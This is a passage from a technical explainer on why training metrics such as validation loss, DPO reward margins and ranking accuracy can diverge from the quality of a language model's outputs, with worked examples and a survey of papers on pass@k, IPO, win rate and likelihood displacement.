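A similar divergence occurs in pretraining. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that benchmark scores kept improving after validation loss had begun to rise. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the lowest loss. If the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.2 to 3.5, the model still chooses correctly, and by a wider margin.

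A rising validation loss is not always harmless. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128. They recommend stopping once the model predicts almost every training token correctly, but Qwen3-4B did not reach that point until 16 epochs, when its accuracy had already slipped to 25.7%. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that mathematical accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then declined as validation loss began to rise. The rise came from high-entropy tokens, while loss on low-entropy tokens stayed near zero. High-entropy tokens include both harmless choices of wording and real decisions about how to solve a problem, and the average loss doesn't separate them.

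### The most probable text is often poor

Fine-tuning makes good answers more probable, but research on decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, has shown that a model's most probable answer is often not good. Beam search is a decoding method that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that beam search and other methods that maximize probability produce bland or incoherent text, or text that gets stuck in loops. It proposes nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from a small set of tokens that together hold most of the probability.

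Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured where higher likelihood stops predicting higher human ratings. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate, on a five-point scale, 100 text continuations with a wide range of log-likelihoods under GPT-2. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. In one of their examples, a sensible continuation of an article about the Atlanta Falcons football team had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that repeated the article's opening had a log-likelihood of −14.

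Less than 0.5% of the model's total probability lay beyond the turning point. Log-likelihood was therefore a fair guide to quality for nearly all the text the model would produce by ordinary sampling, but a bad one for the most probable text. This is a clear example of extremal Goodhart, because searching for the most probable text leads to the region where the relationship reverses.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search that finds a machine translation model's most probable translation of a sentence. On a standard English-German test set, that translation was empty for more than half the sentences. Beam search produced better translations because it usually failed to find the most probable one, even when it kept 100 candidates.

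This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the translation gets longer. Suppose a good translation has 25 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, so the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable as the good one. Random sampling would still produce an empty translation only once in a thousand attempts, because many good translations share the rest of the probability.

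Outputs can also become too short when beam search keeps more candidates. In *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, the score for overlap with reference translations peaked at ten candidates, and with more than ten the translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example where exact search ranked the empty translation first and the best of the top ten translations last.

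However, the failure depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "sang" from "sing". The empty output was almost never the most probable one. This fits the explanation above, since an inflected form is short and usually has only one correct spelling. All these experiments used models from before modern post-training, so a number such as −58 has no special meaning for a current assistant.

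### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is often followed by reinforcement learning, and developers commonly start the second stage from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice in a study of mathematical reasoning that used more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B with different numbers of examples and epochs, trained each resulting model with GRPO, and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Mistral's accuracy after fine-tuning improved with up to four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two.

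Kang and colleagues proposed two other predictors. One is the loss on held-out reasoning examples. The other is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A large $k$ might be more informative. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. Another model solves each problem 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is only 10% but its pass@64 is 99.9%. GRPO can improve the second model on every problem, but it gets no training signal from the first, because all of that model's attempts at a given problem earn the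 same reward.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each predictor ranked the models (Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking). They also fitted a line to half the models and measured how much of the variation among the other half it predicted (R²).

| Predictor | Spearman, Llama | Spearman, Mistral | R², Llama | R², Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
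| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

A second experiment varied which examples went into the fine-tuning data, for instance by selecting the shortest or longest solutions. Held-out loss was not useful for comparing these datasets because each had its own kind of validation text. Pass@64 had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final results, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1.

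These correlations are high, but each was calculated from only 10 to 17 models, and the R² values for Mistral in the table have standard errors of 0.26 to 0.38. Kang and colleagues excluded Qwen3 because its fine-tuned versions ended up close together after reinforcement learning.

Their result can be reconciled with that of InstructGPT, where a rising validation loss was safe to ignore, if the loss rises because the model has concentrated its probability on fewer answers. The model's typical answer may then get better, while reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to choose from. Kopiczko and colleagues measured accuracy before any reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether the gains from 32 epochs would last through it.

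Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, looked for this loss of variety in coding models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs and then ran GRPO from each checkpoint, with three random seeds. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187 and lowered token entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. But the best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481, so the checkpoint that had the highest pass@1 before GRPO reached the lowest pass@10 during it.

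Their explanation is that GRPO gets no gradient from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, which reaches 50% when $p$ falls to 0.083. In one run from the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, pass@1 had dropped to 0.020 by step 200, and at that rate 85% of groups contain only failures. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B began with a pass@1 of at least 0.35, far above 0.083, and its checkpoints all did about equally well.

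The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers, which come from 40 problems with 20 attempts each and use the peak score from each run. In an evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the least fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint and 0.553 for the most, and every checkpoint scored lower than it had before GRPO. Entropy (correlation 0.69) predicted the outcome no better than pass@1 with its sign reversed (correlation −0.75 before reversal), since both mostly tracked the number of epochs. Pass@64, which was a strong predictor for Kang and colleagues, barely varied between the checkpoints.

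In other experiments, accuracy after fine-tuning made little difference to the final result. *PRIOR* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to three checkpoints of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. Their accuracies rose from 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% to 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%, respectively. Without tools, the three had started within four points of one another, so the initial gap mostly reflected how well they used the tools. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. Still, fine-tuning on just eight examples with the right format but corrupted reasoning raised the final accuracy from 35.0% to 69.3%.

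Pass@k has the most support as a replacement for pass@1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. But pass@k only works where a program can check answers, and it gives credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing has a pass@64 of almost 100%. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that a higher pass@k doesn't guarantee that training has preserved the starting model's range of abilities.

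### Where log-likelihood is still useful

Validation loss tracks quality better when the held-out text resembles the task. *SuperValid* (2026) finds that ordinary validation loss is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities, but that loss on synthetic text about the knowledge benchmarks test correlates strongly with them. The correlation holds across several model sizes and architectures. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the synthetic text is derived from the same benchmarks used to measure ability.

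Loss can also be the steadier measurement when models are small and benchmark scores are noisy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of pretraining a model with 150 million parameters. All seven methods that lowered validation loss also beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, though they ranked differently by loss than by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, which noise in a single benchmark can easily hide. This result and the study by Kang and colleagues both support using loss to compare similar models on the same held-out text, with the same tokenizer.

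Loss also takes little compute to measure, since it requires one pass over each reference answer and no judge. Its known values help to catch bugs. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens has a loss of ln 150,000, or 11.9. If a pretrained model starts fine-tuning near that value, there is a basic error, such as the wrong tokenizer. A loss near zero at the first step suggests that the model has access to the tokens it has to predict. Training on a handful of examples should bring the loss on them close to zero, and if it doesn't, the gradients or the learning rate may be wrong.

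Some bugs, such as the faulty loss mask, can leave the loss normal, so developers also read the model's output. Lambert provides a small training script that prints answers to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At the start, the base model rambles and repeats the prompt. If training is working, after a few hundred steps the model gives concise answers that stop properly.

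## Reward margins and ranking accuracy

Log-likelihood measures the probability a model assigns to a single text, while preference training compares two texts. Developers who use DPO usually track three metrics on the pairs in their dataset: the loss, the reward margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly. All three can improve while the model's own answers get worse.

### What the DPO loss constrains

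The reward margin $m$ can be rearranged as a difference between two log-ratios, multiplied by β. Each log-ratio is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m = \beta\left[\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

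The reference model is frozen, so its log-ratio is constant for each pair. The policy affects the loss only through the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. If training divides both probabilities by ten, the margin and the loss stay the same.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response to a prompt a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, which leaves 0.70 for all other responses. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. With β at 0.1, here are two updates that training could make:

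| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Update A | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.230 | −0.691 | 0.461 | 0.489 |
| Update B | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.40 | +0.110 | −0.351 | 0.461 | 0.489 |

Both updates raise the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's from 2 to 200. The log-ratio difference is ln 100, or 4.61, in both cases, so the margin and the loss are identical. After update B, the policy gives the chosen response 60% of the time. After update A, it gives that response 2% of the time, and 98% of its answers are responses outside the pair. The quality of those answers doesn't affect the loss.

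The KL divergence doesn't necessarily reveal the problem with update A either. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the reference model is 0.28 nats after update A and 0.42 after update B, even though update A looks worse. The divergence would be much larger if the extra probability went to a response that the reference model almost never gave.

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknowns. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can fall together towards zero without changing the loss, but they can rise together only until they add up to 1. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) extends this to a whole dataset and shows that some policies with the lowest possible DPO loss put nearly all their probability on responses that aren't in the training data. To reach that loss, a policy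 only has to give every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response some probability, however small.

The logarithm also makes it easier to widen a margin by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the chosen one's, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. In the example, subtracting 0.05 from the rejected response's probability raises the log-ratio by 0.69, while adding 0.05 to the chosen one's raises it by only 0.22. In practice, training often lowers both probabilities, as it did in the run that Tang rejected.

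### Why the margin has no ceiling

Most preference datasets contain one verdict per pair. For such a pair, the loss falls with every increase in the margin. It is 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it never reaches zero. The gradient shows how hard training pushes at each point:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

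The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Each pair's gradient therefore shrinks as its margin grows, but it always favors a larger margin. If the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every pair a positive margin, the pairs don't conflict and nothing in the loss stops the margins from growing. A network with billions of weights can usually separate a few thousand pairs.

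Disagreement between labelers would set a limit if the dataset recorded it. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the ratio that a perfectly trained policy would reach:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

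If 80% of people agree and β is 0.1, the best margin is ln 4, or 1.39, and the ratio grows by a factor of 4 to the tenth power, about a million, which is a large but finite change. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have a single rater or give only the majority's choice. Each pair then looks unanimous, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the best ratio is infinite for any β. The KL penalty from which DPO takes its β no longer limits the policy.

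Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that removing the separate reward model also removes a source of regularization, so DPO can drift towards a policy that always gives the same response. Instead of a Bradley-Terry score, IPO maximizes the average probability that people prefer the policy's response, with a KL penalty. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to IPO's objective but raises the corresponding Bradley-Terry score difference from 4.60 to 6.91. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL penalty, whereas IPO's preference probabilities are bounded.

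The resulting loss on a dataset of pairs is a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio difference, the part of the margin in square brackets above. With β at 0.1, the target for $h$ is 5. IPO's loss is 25 at $h = 0$, falls to 0.16 at $h = 4.61$, and rises back to 25 at $h = 10$, where DPO's loss would be 0.313 and still falling. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that in a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues with only a few possible actions, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

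IPO doesn't distinguish update A from update B, because both have the same $h$ and therefore the same loss of 0.16. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general criticism that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but not the probabilities themselves. IPO therefore solves the problem of endless growth but not the problem of unseen responses. It also sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better.

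Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, let the target margin vary. They take two preference pairs, label which one shows the stronger preference, and train the model to give that pair a wider margin. Here too, the margins had no upper limit, which made the loss fluctuate rapidly and sometimes explode, so they clipped the weaker pair's margin to a fixed range.

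### Why wrongly ordered pairs stay wrong

Ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Implicit-reward accuracy counts it as correct if the margin is positive, which only requires the policy to favour the chosen response more than the reference model did. The two can differ widely. Suppose the reference model favours the chosen response by 10 nats in one pair and the rejected response by 10 nats in another, and training shifts both log-ratios by 5 nats towards the chosen response. With β at 0.1, the loss on each pair falls from 0.693 to 0.474 and implicit-reward accuracy is 100%, but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

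Chen and colleagues prove how low the loss has to go before a pair changes order. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The margin is β times the sum of the policy's log-ratio and $c$, so the policy's log-ratio is at least zero exactly when the margin is at least βc. In terms of the loss, the pair is in the right order if and only if:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \leq -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

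With β at 0.1, the required loss falls quickly as the reference model's error grows:

| Reference model's preference for the rejected response | Loss at which the order changes |
|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.598 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 |

A gap of 20 nats over a response of 200 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token. The loss also has no term that directs training towards pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so two pairs with the same margin get the same weight, even if the policy ranked one correctly from the start and still ranks the other wrongly by 50 nats.

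Chen and colleagues measured how often the order changes in practice by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and found that when the validation loss was at its lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ordered correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones.

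IPO has a related limit. Even if training reaches its target exactly, the log-ratio moves by only 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1, so pairs that the reference model orders wrongly by more than 5 nats stay wrong.

Finished models also have low ranking accuracy. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and preferences. For a model trained perfectly on the true preference shares, the formula above gives a median estimate of 99% over a range of β values. Averaging log-likelihood per token instead of summing it raised the observed accuracy to 54%, compared with an estimated 98% under perfect training. Three other tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored between 40% and 42% with sums and 53% or 54% with averages.

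These low figures are a weak guide to how good the models are. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have a lower total probability, which reduces ranking accuracy. A chatbot also never has to choose between the two responses in a dataset, and it may be extremely unlikely to write either. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their result does show that a falling DPO loss is poor evidence that the policy has learned the order of its own training pairs.

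### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated answers. They took checkpoints from one epoch of DPO training with Pythia 2.8B, generated answers to 500 training prompts with each, and used a GPT-4 judge to compute win rates. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test pairs, whose rise is the usual signal to stop training, was still falling.

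In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence by multiplying the reference log-ratio in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. They trained a model for each of nine values and compared the best checkpoints. With larger factors, the models stayed closer to the starting weights, and ranking accuracy and win rate again rose together. With smaller factors, the models moved further away and the two measures diverged.

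Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model learned in pretraining. Their experiments don't test this explanation, but the pattern fits over-optimization. It also matches what Shi and colleagues saw when their likelihood gap grew too large, and later DPO runs by Rafailov and colleagues in which loss and win rate diverged. The win-rate evidence comes from one model, one dataset and one automated judge, so it doesn't show at what distance the pattern would appear in other models.

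Accuracy and win rate can also order training methods differently. Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which preference pairs to compare. One gave every pair equal representation, and the other drew pairs at random, so strong preferences appeared more often. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, equal representation gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline. The gain came from pairs with weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. Random sampling gave a higher win rate. Accuracy counts a near-tie and an obvious difference equally, so a model can score higher by learning distinctions that hardly matter to readers.

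### An argument for win rate alone

If margins and ranking accuracy are unreliable, developers need a reason to trust some other measure. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support. They start from prompts, pairs of responses and labels for the better response. They consider any rule that scores a model against an opponent, and require the rule to have two properties.

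Preference-consistency applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed response, different from the other's. It requires the model's score to increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Without this requirement, a model could get a high score for a response that people dislike.

The response that labelers prefer may not be the better one. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that the preference probability depends on the setting in which the labels are collected. If hurried labelers favour a confident false answer over a cautious true one, a preference-consistent evaluation must favour it too. Preference-consistency is therefore a reasonable premise for measuring what these labelers prefer, but a much less reasonable one for measuring output quality, especially when the judge is an unreliable model.

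Prevalence-consistency says that each comparison must count in proportion to how often it occurs. The requirement applies separately to responses, prompts and opponents:

- If a model behaves like one policy 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score is 70% of the first policy's score plus 30% of the second's. A plain average of this kind ignores variety and rare disasters. One dangerous answer in a thousand lowers the score by at most a thousandth of the range, although a developer might refuse to release the model because of it.
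- If 90% of prompts are about cooking and 10% about medicine, the score is 90% of the cooking score plus 10% of the medical score. A developer can change the mix of prompts to give medicine more weight, but cannot express a rule such as "the medical score must never fall below 60%".
- If the opponent is a mixture of two models, the score is the matching average of the scores against each. The result then depends on whom the developer picks as the opponent. People's preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Zhang and Ranganath allow for an opponent that is trained at the same time, and in that case there is no single fixed comparison to average over.

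Variety in a model's responses matters even within their own analysis. They show that when a model trains on the preferred responses from its own output, its expected win rate over its old self is 0.5 plus twice the variance in its original responses' win rates against each other. Suppose a model gives two responses equally often and people prefer one of them 90% of the time. Against a random response from the model, the better one wins 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. The variance is 0.04, so the expected win rate after training is 58%. A model that always gives the same response has zero variance and gains nothing. Average win rate is therefore not enough to judge how promising a model is for further training.

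If we accept both premises, the conclusion follows quickly. Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, and the same is true of prompts and opponents. Prevalence-consistency breaks the score into an average over these simple cases, and preference-consistency fixes the form of each one:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\left[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\right]$$

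Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is now any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate, calculated from probabilities. Ranking accuracy does not have this form because it gives equal weight to every pair in a fixed set, however rarely the policy would generate those responses.

The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has a 95% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. The first has the higher average probability, 60% against 57.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, the second has the higher average, 0.78 against 0.41. The proof leaves a family of measures, and the developer still has to choose one.

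### A lower DPO loss and a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath show that the DPO loss can improve without an improvement in win rate. Update A shows this for a fixed dataset, since the loss contains no information about unseen responses. They argue that fresh data wouldn't fully solve the problem. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses. People prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time, the middle one to the worst 60% of the time, and the best to the worst 93% of the time. Each training pair consists of a new response from the policy and one from the starting model, the labels follow the true probabilities, and β is 1.

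| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate over the starting model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.686 | 50.9% | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 77.9% | 1.52 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.588 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| S | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.638 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

Q gives the best response 80% of the time and has by far the highest win rate, yet its loss is worse than the starting model's. P hardly changes anything and has a lower loss than Q. (Zhang and Ranganath print losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for P and Q. Those figures don't follow from the probabilities they state, so the table has recalculated values, which put the two policies in the same order.)

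The loss is a cross-entropy, so it penalizes Q when its implied preference probabilities differ from those of the labelers. Compared with the starting model, Q has reduced the probability of the middle response far more than that of the worst one, so it implies only a 0.4% chance that people prefer the middle response to the worst. The true figure is 60%. Only 10% of comparisons are between these two responses, but they account for almost 40% of Q's loss. Win rate depends on how good the policy's responses are, and Q almost always gives a better response than the middle one.

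Training can reduce the DPO loss while making a model worse on both quantities that DPO is supposed to balance, win rate and closeness to the reference model. Going from S to R would reduce the loss from 0.638 to 0.588, but the win rate would fall and the KL divergence would rise. This addresses the possible objection that Q has moved far from the reference model, which DPO also aims to stay near. The differences between R and S are small, and the example proves only that such a step is possible, not that it is common.

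Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss, but they don't claim that optimizing win rate directly is an easy alternative. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with several objectives that target win rate, including ordinary RLHF, the win rate over the starting model on one dataset ranged from 34% to 70%. No variant was consistently the best, and having the right objective didn't help much when the optimizer failed to improve it.

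### Margins and task scores within a run

Win rates describe general answers, but a growing margin might also harm particular skills. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) varied β when training Llama 2 7B with DPO and found a correlation of −0.91 between the preference margin and performance on logic probes, based on 13 data points. Because this correlation compares different settings of β, which affects the rest of training as well as the margin, it doesn't show what happens as the margin grows in a single run. Tests of ability can also disagree with each other. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems peaked at a β of 0.02, while the logic probes were strongly negative.

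*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tracked the margin and task scores through the same runs. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 549 preference pairs about company filings, with eight random seeds and 180 updates per seed. Most pairs contained a long, detailed analysis and a shortened version without its figures and dates. The rest contained a correct tool call and the same call with the wrong tool name. The loss used the average log-likelihood per token, with β at 0.5, and included a supervised term to keep the chosen responses probable.

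Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. Extraction asks for a company's stock symbol, a section and a filing date. Tool calling asks for a function name and its arguments. Routing asks for one of five category labels. The averages over the eight seeds were:

| Checkpoint | Margin | Extraction | Tool calling | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Update 20 | 0.75 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% |
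| Margin passes 1 | 1.09 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Margin passes 3 | 3.12 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Margin passes 5 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| Update 180 | 6.73 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

The reward margin rose throughout, while scores on the three tasks changed in different ways. Extraction finished within a point of where it began, and tool calling dipped and then largely recovered. Routing fell 35 points by the time the margin reached 3, then regained five as the margin more than doubled. At routing's lowest point, the model invented labels in 20% of its answers, such as one for total revenues in a particular quarter. Invented labels later became rarer, while the share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, from 15% at update 20 to 26% at the end.

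The final margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on held-out ones, so overfitting to the preference pairs doesn't explain the 30-point loss in routing. A fall in the probability of chosen responses doesn't explain it either, because their implicit rewards stayed close to zero and at least 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses. A margin of 7 at this β means the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of about 1.2 million per token. The supervised term seems to have prevented anything like update A on the training pairs, but routing still got worse.

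It is less clear whether the growing margin caused the drop in routing. More than a quarter of the final drop had occurred by update 20, when the margin was only 0.75, and Yuan notes that the constant learning rate without warm-up may be partly responsible. The study had no run without the supervised term and none with a bounded loss such as IPO. A conflict of formats is a plausible explanation, since the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers and routing requires a single short label, but three tasks are too few to test it. The study's strength is that Yuan fixed the analysis before running six of the eight seeds, and routing fell by at least 16 points in every one of them.

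Tracking the log-likelihood of correct answers would have shown which tasks were damaged most, but not by how much. It fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calling and 1.47 on routing, while the task score dropped 3.5 points on tool calling and 30 on routing. Exact string matching also overstated the damage to extraction. It gave a score of 62% when the margin reached 3, because the model had begun to write section names in a different form, such as "1" for "Item 1". Counting both forms as correct gives 98.8%.

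The margin depends on how a developer computes it. Yuan trained with the base model's weights compressed to four bits. When Yuan loaded the same trained adapters (small sets of added weights) onto the uncompressed model, the final training margin was 2.95 instead of 7.12. A rule to stop training at a margin of 3 would have ended these runs about halfway through if the margin were measured on the four-bit model, but the average margin on the uncompressed model never reached 3.

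## When preferred answers become less likely

A DPO margin can widen while the probability of the chosen response falls, as it did after update A in the example above and in the run that Tang rejected. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred if training has lowered the preference loss and also lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses:

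$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

They use the same comparison, without the averages, for a single pair.

Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose together. Displacement is benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A training log normally contains the log-likelihoods of only the chosen and rejected responses, so both kinds of displacement look the same in it.

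### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one randomly selected prompt with a single pair of one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and some of the words whose probability rose most.

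| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No, with a space before it | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | |

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. How far the preferred answer's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm. In the last row, Llama-3-8B's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but to other spellings of "Yes". Gemma-2B's preferred answer lost less, but partly to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the supervised stage and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

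### How pushing one answer down lowers another

This can happen because of how a language model calculates probabilities in its last step. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), and a softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. A token gets a high logit when its unembedding points in a similar direction to $h$.

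For two one-token answers to the same prompt, the difference in log-probability is just the difference in logits, or $(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h$. The fastest way to widen it by changing $h$ is to move $h$ along the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This move affects the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

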